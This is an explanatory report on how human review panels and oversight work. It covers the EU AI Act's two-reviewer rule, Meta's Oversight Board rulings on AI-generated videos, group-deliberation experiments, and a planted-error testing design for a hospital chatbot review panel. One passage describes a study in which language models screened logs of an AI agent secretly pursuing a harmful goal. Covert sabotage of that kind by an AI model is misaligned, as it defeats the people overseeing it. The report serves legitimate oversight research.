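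The EDPS's 2025 guidance describes cases that fit Green's account. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, 95% of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove that officers stopped thinking, since they may have agreed with a good tool. In a clearer case from Poland, advisers at job centres could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

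The EDPS replies that oversight can still be effective, and takes four necessary conditions from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting to protect the people affected.

Article 14(5) gives reviewers a good way to intervene. In most human oversight, the machine's output takes effect unless someone steps in. Under this rule, a match has no effect until two people confirm it, so a reviewer who is unsure can decline. How much information reviewers have depends on how the organisation designs the review, and it can let them see the original footage as well as the cropped face.

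Reviewers' freedom and intentions are harder to secure by law. A reviewer may have the authority to reject a match and still fear the consequences if it later proves correct. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two reviewers with the same employer face the same pressure, which is another reason they might make the same mistakes. Recital 73 allows one of them to come from a different organisation, which an employer could use to make the checks more independent.

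The EDPS agrees with Green that oversight can create a false sense of security and cannot rescue a fundamentally flawed system, and it suggests public evaluation and approval before deployment. They still disagree about how often organisations will meet the four conditions and whether meeting them is enough. Only measurement can settle that, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of false matches that reviewers must catch, and a log of two confirmations is not evidence that either person looked closely.

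The EDPS checklist, a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, goes further by recommending recording how often reviewers agree, testing how they decide without the system's help, and, as Neely also suggests, regularly planting errors for them to catch. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already face planted errors. Their software adds images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells them which ones they missed.

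The stadium could also use a test like this to estimate r. Suppose it plants 100 false matches and each reviewer misses 20. If both miss the same 10, r is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38, and the second reviewer catches half of the false matches the first misses. If both miss the same 18, r is about 0.88, and the second reviewer catches only two of the 20 the first misses.

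## Meta's Oversight Board as a working review panel

Meta's Oversight Board is a standing panel of outside experts who review whether Meta was right to remove a post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, or to leave it up. The Board publishes the reasons for its decisions, so it leaves a much fuller record than two people confirming a face match, who may leave only a log entry. It began work in 2020, with academics, media veterans and civil society figures among its members, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

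Automated systems make many of the decisions that reach the Board, or determine whether any Meta employee looks at a post. Board members can't test those systems the way a hospital panel can test a chatbot. They judge one result at a time and try to work out from it what is wrong with the system.

### One case from appeal to publication

On 15 June 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never prioritized it for human review. Another automated system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never got to it because Meta flags more posts than they can check.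 One of the six users appealed to Meta without success, and then to the Board.

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of at least three members selects cases by majority vote, and the full Board can overrule it. The Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) favours cases that could set a precedent and affect many people, from a range of countries and languages. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the committee selected the Haifa video on 18 November 2025.

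The Board's staff then randomly assign the case to five available members, at least one of whom must come from the region the post mainly affects. The Board keeps the panelists' names secret for their safety.

Next, the panel receives a file with the user's statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's reasons for its decision. It can also consult outside experts and question Meta. In this case the user, who showed no sign of knowing that the video was fake, complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts". The public sent six usable comments, four from Europe, two from the United States and none from Israel or Iran. Meta explained that its software could automatically label AI-generated still images but not video. For video, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI. The Board also searched Meta's platforms and found several copies of the video still circulating weeks later without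 a label.

The panel's most productive step was to ask Meta who ran the page. Only Meta could find out, and it had not looked. When it did, it found fake identities and artificially inflated engagement, and it disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video. Unlike in a hidden profile, nobody on the panel had the missing facts, so the panel had to get Meta to find them.

The panel deliberates in private, and a staff member may take notes. All five members must take part and vote. If one can't attend, the Board reschedules the meeting or replaces that member. The panel then drafts a decision with its reasons, its recommendations and any dissenting views. Every Board member can comment on the draft, and a majority of the full Board must approve it. A majority can also send the case to a new panel. The Board published its decision on the Haifa video on 10 March 2026.

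### What the full vote adds, and how members meet

The full Board's vote protects against a randomly drawn panel whose majority disagrees with the Board's. Suppose that 12 of 20 members would remove a post and eight would leave it up. If we ignore the regional seat, a random panel of five would have a majority for leaving it up about 30% of the time. The four panels that scored cancer research applications had no such check.

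Review by the other members is a weaker check than a second panel working independently, because they start from a draft that already argues for one answer. The panel alone decides urgent cases, which it must finish within 30 days, and cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake.

The bylaws specify how the full Board and its committees can meet, but not whether panels deliberate in person or remotely. The full Board should meet in person once a year, and members may join remotely only in exceptional circumstances. Committees can meet in person or remotely. Since the Board recruits from seven world regions, its five-person panels presumably meet mostly by video. If so, the annual meeting gives members a chance to build trust, which seems to develop more slowly on video.

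### The verdict on the Haifa video

The Board decided that Meta should have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label, which warns that AI content could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Meta's rules require removal only if a post is likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, and the Board thought this post was not likely to do so. Meta had argued that no partner organisation had flagged the video. The Board replied that Meta should be able to assess harm for itself, especially during a war.

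Some members thought a label was too weak unless Meta also showed the post to fewer people. They argued that Meta's definition of harm leaves out slower damage, for example when people can no longer find the credible information they need to hold a government to account.

By then the post was gone, so the panel's verdict could have less effect on the handling of this video than its questions already had. Meta's staff first examined the video only after the Board selected the case, and they concluded that it was too late for a label to be useful.

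The seven recommendations could still affect other posts. The Board asked Meta to write separate rules for AI-generated content, apply the high-risk labels much more often, and invest in better detection. It also wanted Meta to mark the output of its own AI tools, show users where content came from, publish the penalties for hiding AI use, and stop depending on outside partners to flag dangerous falsehoods.

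Meta replied on 8 May, a day before its 60-day deadline. Mansour (2026), in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, described the reply on behalf of the Board:

| Meta's answer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Declined | 1 (separate rules for AI content) |
| Already part of its work | 1 (less dependence on outside partners) |
| Partly implemented | 3 |
| Assessing whether it is feasible | 2 |

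Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, called partial implementation "not good enough" and complained that Meta had been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years.

### Published dissent

Members disagreed more openly in a later case. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". She and another user reported it. Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer, either after the reports or after both appealed.

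Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the company's reasons for leaving the video up. It read the sentence as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them, and thought the video was probably meant to be funny. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) overturned that decision, but its members disagreed on two questions:

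| Question | Majority | Minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Was the video hate speech? | Yes. It accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, so Meta had to remove it. | No. It attacked the politician's supposed opinions, and political speech deserves more protection. |
| If it had not been hate speech, how should Meta have dealt with the deception? | Add a "High Risk AI" label. | Some members wanted the milder "AI Info" label. Others wanted Meta to remove the video. |

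The members all read the same sentence, and no further fact could prove whether "they" meant all refugees. Interpreting the sentence was therefore a judgement task, and readers can decide from the published reasons which side argued better.

But the Board's summary does not say how many members were on each side. A "majority" could mean a margin of one vote or nearly everyone, and it is unclear whether the members who rejected the hate speech finding are the ones who wanted the milder label. A hospital that received a verdict like this about its chatbot would want to know how close the vote was, and a panel can publish the count without naming members.

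Published dissent also lets outsiders follow an argument from one case to the next. In March, only some members wanted Meta to reduce the reach of posts with a high-risk label. In September, the Board recommended that such posts appear lower in users' feeds, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (2026). The minority may have persuaded their colleagues, or the second case may have made the problem look worse.

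Meta said it would comply with the ruling within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Meta can reject the nine recommendations that came with the ruling.

### A few dozen decisions and a million appeals

In its first annual report, the Board counted more than a million appeals between October 2020 and the end of 2021. It published 20 decisions in 2021, fewer than one for every 50,000 appeals. It now seems to take more cases. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes case number 43 for 2026, which the Board selected in June. If the numbers run in sequence, the Board handles several dozen cases a year, though it does not finish all of them. Even 100 decisions would be a tiny share of a million appeals, and most of Meta's decisions are never appealed.

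Each case also takes months. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) gives the dates for the councillor's case, and the table compares that case with two others about AI-generated video.

| Case | Selected | Decided | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haifa video | 18 November 2025 | 10 March 2026 | 112 |
| Scottish councillor | 21 May 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 119 |
| Health campaigner | 18 June 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 91 |

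All three missed the Board's target of 90 days, the last by one day. The target has also become easier to meet. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review* (2024) counted the 90 days from the appeal. The 2025 bylaws count them from the announcement that the Board has selected the case, and allow up to 90 days before that for the selection. The ruling on the Haifa video came almost nine months after the post, well after the 12-day war had ended.

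Human review can be faster if each case gets less attention. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between social media platforms and their users in the EU, issued more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, and its average case took a few weeks (*Transparency Report*, 2025). Appeals Centre Europe (2026) counted more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could review the content. People mostly appeal decisions they think are mistakes, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. The Oversight Board's rulings are an even worse guide to Meta's error rate, because the Board picks difficult and important cases.

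A hospital panel would face the same gap on a smaller scale. If the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a day and the panel reads 50 transcripts a week, it sees one conversation in 280. How the hospital chooses those 50 could matter more than how well the panel discusses them. The Board hears mainly about mistakes that somebody noticed and cared enough to appeal, but a patient who received a dangerous dose from a chatbot may never realise it. The hospital should therefore give the panel a random sample of transcripts as well as those that patients complain about.

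### Criticisms and the Board's replies

The Board answers the complaint about volume by saying that it chooses cases whose lessons apply to many others. Its best evidence is that Meta has changed some of its rules and practices on the Board's recommendation, since one such change can affect far more people than any single ruling. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits its recommendations with Meta's decision to start labelling AI-created and altered content. Another recommendation led Meta to tell more users when it had removed a post because a government reported it as illegal. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the rate of these notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year.

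The overall figures, however, make the Board look more effective than it is. By the time of the annual report it had made 317 recommendations, and it put 74% in a category that combines those Meta has implemented, those in progress and those Meta says describe work it already does. By that standard, four of the seven recommendations from the Haifa case would probably count as successes, although Meta had not fully carried out any of them as a new measure. Mansour's more recent figure of 75% also includes partial implementation.

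Critics also point out that the Board depends on Meta for money. Meta, then called Facebook, set aside $130 million for the first six years, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook's Content Oversight Board May Take Months for Decisions*. The money goes through a trust, and Meta cannot take it back. The trustees have no say in cases, and Board members cannot be removed because of how they voted. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides how much to give in future, and the Board needs Meta's consent to change the rules on case review. Board members have still criticised the company harshly. In September they called its policies on AI-generated content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

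The Board's dependence on Meta for information is harder to guard against. Meta can refuse a request if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. It answered every question about the Haifa video. But when the Board examined Meta's plan to let users around the world add corrective notes to posts, Meta said that only limited data existed from the American trial (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). An early critique, Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, warned that some problems would probably never come to light, although open interference with the Board would cause a backlash. Neither a panel nor its readers can easily tell whether a company has left something out of an answer.

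The Board's remit is limited too. It cannot review private messages, anything on WhatsApp, or posts in Facebook's marketplace. Its rulings bind Meta only on the post in question and on identical posts in a similar context that Meta judges it has the capacity to find and act on. A user can also end a case by deleting the post. This happened in May 2026 with a fake video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

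The Board's remit is growing, though, and in late 2025 it agreed for the first time to review how Meta disables accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that the Board then raised serious questions about due process. In a report on its first five years, quoted by Social Media Today, the Board defends its record by contrasting it with the time when Meta made these decisions behind closed doors, with little or no public explanation. That is a fair point about openness, but it doesn't show that the Board's decisions are right.

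### What outsiders can judge

Outsiders can check many of the facts in a decision. For example, a news agency had already identified a nearly identical Haifa video as AI-generated, and anyone who watched closely could see unrealistic white birds flying through it. Outsiders can also check whether the Board answered Meta's arguments and treated similar cases alike, but there is no established correct answer to check the verdict against.

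Judging whether a panel used all the relevant evidence is harder. The reasons show which facts ended up in the decision, but not which ones a member mentioned and the others ignored, or which ones nobody raised. The public comments offer a partial check. The Board publishes comments if their senders agree to it, so a researcher could list the points in them and count how many the decision addresses.

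It is hard to tell how reliable the panels' decisions are, because only one panel normally hears each case. When the full Board rejects a panel's draft, a new panel considers the same evidence. Publishing both drafts would show how far the two panels agreed, but the bylaws don't require it, and members must keep deliberations confidential.

The same confidentiality prevents outsiders from knowing who spoke, who interrupted whom and how sure each member was. It may help members speak frankly, and it protects them from threats. But a clear, well-argued decision could come from a panel in which one person did most of the talking, and outsiders would not be able to tell. They also cannot compare panels that met by video with panels that met in person. The Board could make that comparison possible by publishing, for each case, whether the panel met by video or in person, how long it met and the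 vote count, none of which would reveal who said what.

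## Private judgement before and after discussion

A panel that votes only at the end of a meeting can't tell whether the discussion helped. If members also write down a verdict before anyone speaks, the panel can compare the two votes to see who changed their mind. Researchers have used this design mostly with questions that have a numerical answer, because they can then measure whether people moved closer to it.

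### A crowd of 5,180 people in groups of five

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. The 5,180 participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who wrote down the answers but took no part in the debate. Each group had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again.

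Many groups had incomplete answer sheets, so the main analysis covers 280 groups of five, or 1,400 people. The average of the answers that just four groups (20 people) agreed on after talking for a minute had 49.2% less error than the average of the first answers all 1,400 people gave before discussion.

Individuals also improved on the questions they had discussed, where their second answers had 31% less error than their first. Answering a second time explains little of this, because on the questions that groups had not discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

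Comparing the groups with a simple average may make them look better than they were, because a few wild guesses can pull an average far from the truth. But the agreed answers were also more accurate than those produced by seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, including taking the middle one or following the most confident person, so the groups must have done more than discard wild guesses. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 20 groups of students, most said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

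### Why one group is not enough

One group's answer was no better than the average of five people's private first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Groups had an advantage once there were three of them, and a clear advantage with four.

The explanation is that an average can be wrong in two ways. If most people guess too low, averaging more of them doesn't help, because they share the same bias. If their guesses are merely scattered, the errors cancel out as the number of guesses grows. For independent answers,

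expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of answers averaged

After discussion, the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Discussion also brought the answers of members within each group closer together, but it increased the differences between groups.

Suppose people's private guesses at the height of a tower are 10 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. After discussion, the groups' answers are 6 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 12 metres.

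| Groups of five | Squared error if we average the groups' answers | Squared error if we average the same people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 108 | 140 |
| 4 | 72 | 120 |
| 280 | 37 | 100 |

With one group, the smaller bias exactly offsets the larger scatter. With four groups, most of the scatter is gone and the bias is still smaller, so the four groups are more accurate than the private guesses of all 1,400 people.

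Similarly, when panels scored cancer research applications, agreement rose within each panel but not between panels. An applicant judged by one panel has reason to complain about that, but a funder or hospital that combines several panels' verdicts can benefit, because separate panels are less likely to err in the same direction. In the Buenos Aires data, averages of people's second answers had 26% less error when each person came from a different group than when they came from the same groups. A hospital with 15 qualified reviewers might therefore do better with three separate panels of five than with one meeting of 15, at least for its most serious cases, though nobody has tested this with safety verdicts.

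### The same experiment by text chat

In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 125 groups of four who discussed the questions by text chat. On a standardised scale, the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first guesses. So people can benefit from discussion without being in the same room, although the researchers did not compare chat with other media.

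The researchers could also see from the chat logs how groups reached their answers. Some groups swapped guesses and settled on a number in between. Others broke the question down, so that a group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower might compare it to a building with 100 storeys of about 3.5 metres each. These groups tended to be more accurate, even though their members had started out no more accurate than anyone else.

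To test whether the reasoning caused the improvement, the researchers told half of another 60 groups to break the question down and the other half to share and combine their guesses. The groups that broke it down made smaller errors, but the difference was only 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval −0.09 to 0.61), so the true benefit could be negligible. In a third experiment, people who broke questions down together were more accurate afterwards than people who did so alone.

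Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues caution that their findings apply most directly to numerical estimates. A review panel usually chooses between categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", and it is unclear whether groups would gain as much in those choices.

### Opinions that converge without improving

Six years before the Buenos Aires paper, a well-known experiment seemed to show that people should keep their answers to themselves. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and paid them for accurate answers to questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students could not talk to each other, and each answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers, or nothing,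 depending on the question.

When students saw other people's answers, their own became much more alike, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, yet the students became more confident.

This does not mean that individuals learned nothing. If we measure all errors as squares, then

error of the average = average error of the members − diversity of their answers

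where diversity is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. Suppose two reviewers estimate what percentage of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. One guesses 2% and the other 10%, and the truth is 8%. Their squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. Each guess is 4 points from their mean of 6%, so diversity is 16, and the squared error of the mean is 20 − 16 = 4. If they see each other's guesses and both switch to 6%, their average error falls from 20 to 4. But the panel's estimate is still 6%, exactly as wrong as before. The hospital also loses a useful warning, because it now sees two reviewers who agree instead of two who are far apart.

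Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, found this pattern when they reanalysed six experiments, including the one in Zurich. Opinions converged in 90% of 2,236 trials, and individuals usually became more accurate, even when the group's average got worse. That helps doctors who will go on to make their own decisions, but a panel issues a single verdict, so it should care more about the group's accuracy.

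Unlike the people in Buenos Aires, the students in Zurich saw each other's guesses without the reasons behind them. A student who had guessed 50 murders could see that others had guessed 300, but not whether they knew anything about Swiss crime.

### Who has the most influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argued in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that the effect of social influence depends on who is influential. They randomly assigned participants either to networks, where each person could see some other members' estimates, or to a control group, where people revised their answers alone. In some networks everyone was connected to the same number of people, while in others everyone could see one central person's answer.

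Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports an experiment in which social influence made the group's average answer more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. People with accurate answers changed them less, so the others moved towards them. In networks with a central person, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate that person was.

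This can't fully explain the Zurich result, where nobody had a privileged position either. The average error did fall slightly, and with only 24 groups in each condition, Lorenz and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement.

The argument about influence matters more for ordinary meetings, where a talkative or senior person can become the centre of the network. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) propose a simple way to predict whether this will help, which is to average everyone's first estimates and count the share of people who are on the same side of that average as the truth. If one person dominates and is no more likely than anyone else to be right, this share is roughly the chance that they will pull the group in the right direction.

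Suppose five reviewers estimate that 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, which averages 4%. If the true figure is 6%, only one of the five is above the average, so a dominant member chosen at random has an 80% chance of making the group's estimate worse. If the true figure is 3%, a dominant member chosen at random has an 80% chance of pulling the estimate towards the truth, though one whose own estimate is well below 3% could pull it too far.

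Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found that open discussion sometimes helped and sometimes harmed accuracy, depending on the first estimates, while exchanging only numbers had a more consistent effect. A panel can't use this finding to choose between the two methods, because it doesn't know the correct answer. But it can limit any one member's influence, for instance by having the chair speak last.

*Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) reports that groups performed well when their more skilled members had more influence, and poorly otherwise. In simulations, simple averaging beat discussion when members were about equally skilled. A panel should listen mostly to the pharmacist when judging whether a dose is dangerous. It may lose little by averaging five private scores instead of discussing them if the question is whether a reply sounds kind.

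### AI models in place of people

In September 2026, some of the same researchers tested the procedure on three small language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*). Each model answered alone, then discussed the question with the other two in short chat messages until they agreed. In three of the four studies, each model then gave a private second answer.

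The models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar, rated 100 machine-learning papers that a conference had accepted or rejected, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent at work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. In all four studies, the agreed answers were modestly more accurate than the average of the three models' first answers.

The sabotage study comes closest to what a review panel does. Discussion improved the models' ratings of the 25 records in which the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. It couldn't improve their ratings of the 25 harmless records, because the models had hardly suspected any of those before discussion. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether discussion reduces false alarms.

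Discussion did not improve the performance of three copies of the same model in either study that tested it. In three of the four studies, the best single model did better than the mixed group, although the best model varied by task.

No people took part, so these results do not show that discussion would help a human panel detect sabotage. The models had no senior colleague to fear and did not have to wait for a turn before forming a thought. The result for identical copies also has no human equivalent, since even two pharmacists from the same hospital have treated different patients. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI models, so people and models can respond differently to the same procedure. The safest conclusion is that a hospital using several AI models to screen transcripts should choose different ones and let them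 discuss the difficult cases.

### The nominal group technique and the Delphi method

Long before these experiments, researchers had designed two procedures that combine private judgement with an exchange of views. One is the nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970. Members sit together and silently write down their ideas. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time while a facilitator lists them where everyone can see. The group discusses each idea to clarify it, and then everyone privately ranks or scores the ideas. The name is confusing because people using this technique talk to each other, while the "nominal groups" in brainstorming research never meet.

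The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of questionnaires. Experts answer separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until opinions settle or the facilitator ends it. *BARD* (2020), which describes a method for analysing evidence in groups, lists the defining features of Delphi as anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback, and a final step that combines the answers.

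In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq compared both procedures with open discussion, using 60 groups. Groups that used either procedure produced many more ideas than those that held an open discussion, as expected from production blocking. But the experiment measured only the number of ideas and how satisfied people were, not whether the groups made better decisions.

There is little evidence on how accurate the nominal group technique is. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and others, people who made an estimate, talked and then estimated again were more accurate than people who only talked. People who exchanged written estimates without talking, much as in Delphi, were the least accurate.

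Delphi has a better record overall than groups that meet and talk. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate, one in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Eight studies with varied tasks and procedures are a weak basis for a general rule, and many Delphi experiments had students answer general-knowledge questions.

Anonymity does not protect a group from a mistake that most members find convincing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments with a version of Delphi in which groups easily went wrong on questions with one compelling but false answer. People who first answered "I am not sure" learned more from the others than people who had been confident and wrong. A review form should therefore offer "not sure" as a verdict, so that reviewers don't have to commit to a guess.

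### One review session for a medical chatbot

These findings suggest how a hospital could organise a review in which, for example, a panel of five judges 30 conversations between the chatbot and patients.

Before the meeting, each member reads all 30 conversations alone and marks each reply "safe", "unsafe" or "not sure", with a sentence of explanation. Nobody sees a colleague's verdict or an AI model's label. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding both when clinicians first rate AI-written text. The chair finds that the five members are unanimous on 21 conversations and not on the other nine.

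Members then write down other ways the chatbot could fail, first alone and then in a shared document where they can build on one another's ideas. The patient representative points out that couples often share a phone, so the chatbot might mix up two people's medicines. None of the 30 conversations tests for this, so the engineer adds it to the list of things to try.

**A table of unique facts.** Each member adds a row for something the others probably don't know:

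| Member | Fact | How the others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease | Look it up in a drug reference |
| Engineer | The chatbot loses track of the opening messages in a long conversation | Run a long conversation |
| Nurse | The night telephone line often goes unanswered | Ask for the call records |
| Psychiatrist | Some patients become calm and practical shortly before a suicide attempt | Ask a second psychiatrist |
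| Patient representative | Some patients treat the chatbot's advice as the hospital's official advice | Interview patients from the trial |

The first two rows lead the panel to return to a conversation that everyone had marked "safe". In it, a patient mentioned kidney disease at the start, and the chatbot recommended ibuprofen twenty messages later. The five panelists had been reading quickly, and the advice looked ordinary to them. They would not have discussed this conversation in a meeting that covered only disagreements.

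The panel meets in person or by video to discuss the nine disputed conversations, the one about ibuprofen, and three others chosen at random from those on which everyone agreed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of agreements because both sides may have made the same error. The chair starts with the table of facts, before anyone says which verdict they prefer.

One of the disputed conversations is with the woman who had stopped taking her antidepressants. Two members had marked the chatbot's reply "unsafe", two "safe" and one "not sure". The chair breaks the question into what she had told the chatbot, what its reply left out and what she was likely to do next. The nurse's fact about the night telephone line now matters, because the reply gave that line's number and the woman might have called it and got no answer.

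After the discussion, members privately mark the 13 conversations again. Four now call the reply to the woman "unsafe" and one calls it "safe". The panel's verdict comes from these votes, not from what members seemed to agree on during the discussion.

The engineer still thinks the reply was adequate and writes a short dissent explaining why. The record includes it, along with the vote count for each verdict before and after the discussion, so that reviewers of the chatbot's next version can see which cases were close.

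In the table below, "direct" means that an experiment has tested the step with groups of people doing a similar task. None of those groups reviewed an AI system.

| Step | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private verdicts | Inference | Everyone in the Buenos Aires experiment answered privately first, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise |
| Failures listed by text | Direct | Large groups produced more ideas by typing than by talking |
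| Table of unique facts | Partly direct | Teams shared more unique facts by email and database than in person, but the table itself is an inference |
| Live discussion of disputed points | Direct for estimates, inference for verdicts | Navajas and colleagues; Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues |
| Private second vote | Direct for estimates, inference for verdicts | Navajas and colleagues found that second private answers were, overall, more accurate than agreed ones |
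| Recorded dissent | Inference | The Oversight Board publishes dissent, but nobody has compared its decisions with and without it |

The order of the steps is also partly an inference from media synchronicity theory, which recommends text for passing on information and live talk for agreeing on what it means. In *Getting with the times*, Acai, Sonnadara and O'Neill (2018) gave similar advice to committees that decide whether trainee doctors should progress. They reviewed research on virtual teams and concluded that such teams produce more ideas but find it harder to combine them into a decision. They suggest meeting in person for high-stakes decisions and when a committee is new, and keeping a written record that members can consult later. They chose the studies by their own judgement of quality and relevance, so the review is more useful as sensible advice than as proof.

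### Testing the panel with planted errors

The hospital can find out whether this procedure works by planting conversations that contain known errors. Two clinicians who are not on the panel take real conversations and make some of the replies dangerous, for example by doubling a dose. The chair mixes the altered conversations in with the ordinary ones. Members know that some are plants, but not which.

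Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test in which AI judges were good at spotting facts that had been added to or altered in a clinical note, but hardly better than chance at noticing that a fact had been removed. People may have the same weakness, and a panel can find out by counting missed omissions separately from missed additions and alterations.

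A panel's agreement cannot replace this test, because its members may all miss the same errors. Reviewers' impressions are not much more reliable, since most of the 48 physicians in the heart-sound trial did not report that the AI had got worse.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its panel misses more errors by video than in person. The number of planted errors it needs for each format is about

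n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the panel misses 20% of errors by video and 10% in person, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Planted errors needed per format |
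|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | About 80 |
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 20% and 15% | About 900 |

A panel that reads 50 conversations a week, five of them planted, would need 40 weeks in each format to read 200 planted conversations. It should choose the format for each week at random, so that a difference between the formats isn't just the result of practice or a new version of the chatbot. Even then, the result would apply only to that panel. Ten hospitals that shared a collection of planted conversations could finish in eight weeks and would learn whether the difference holds for more than one group of people.

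A much smaller test can still reveal a serious problem. If a panel misses ten of its first 20 planted errors, its true miss rate is probably between 27% and 73%, and the hospital should act without waiting for another 180.

Because members vote before and after the discussion, the panel can also use the planted errors to test whether discussion helps. Suppose that the majority misses 50 of 200 planted errors in the first vote and 36 in the second, having caught 20 that it missed the first time and missed six that it had caught. If discussion made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur only about once in 100 such tests. The panel should also vote twice on some planted errors without discussing them, as the crowd in Buenos Aires did with half of its questions, in case a second look is enough to improve the vote. For both comparisons, members have to discuss planted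 errors whether or not they disagreed about them at first.

The hospital must also count false alarms, because a panel that marked every reply "unsafe" would catch every planted error. The clinicians should therefore also prepare conversations they have checked and found safe.

Planted errors probably make a panel look better than it is. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searching images for weapons missed a far larger share of them when weapons were rare. If one conversation in ten contains a planted error, but only one in 500 contains a real one, members will be more alert during the test than without it. The hospital can reduce the problem by permanently planting errors at a low rate, which also gives members a reason to keep looking.
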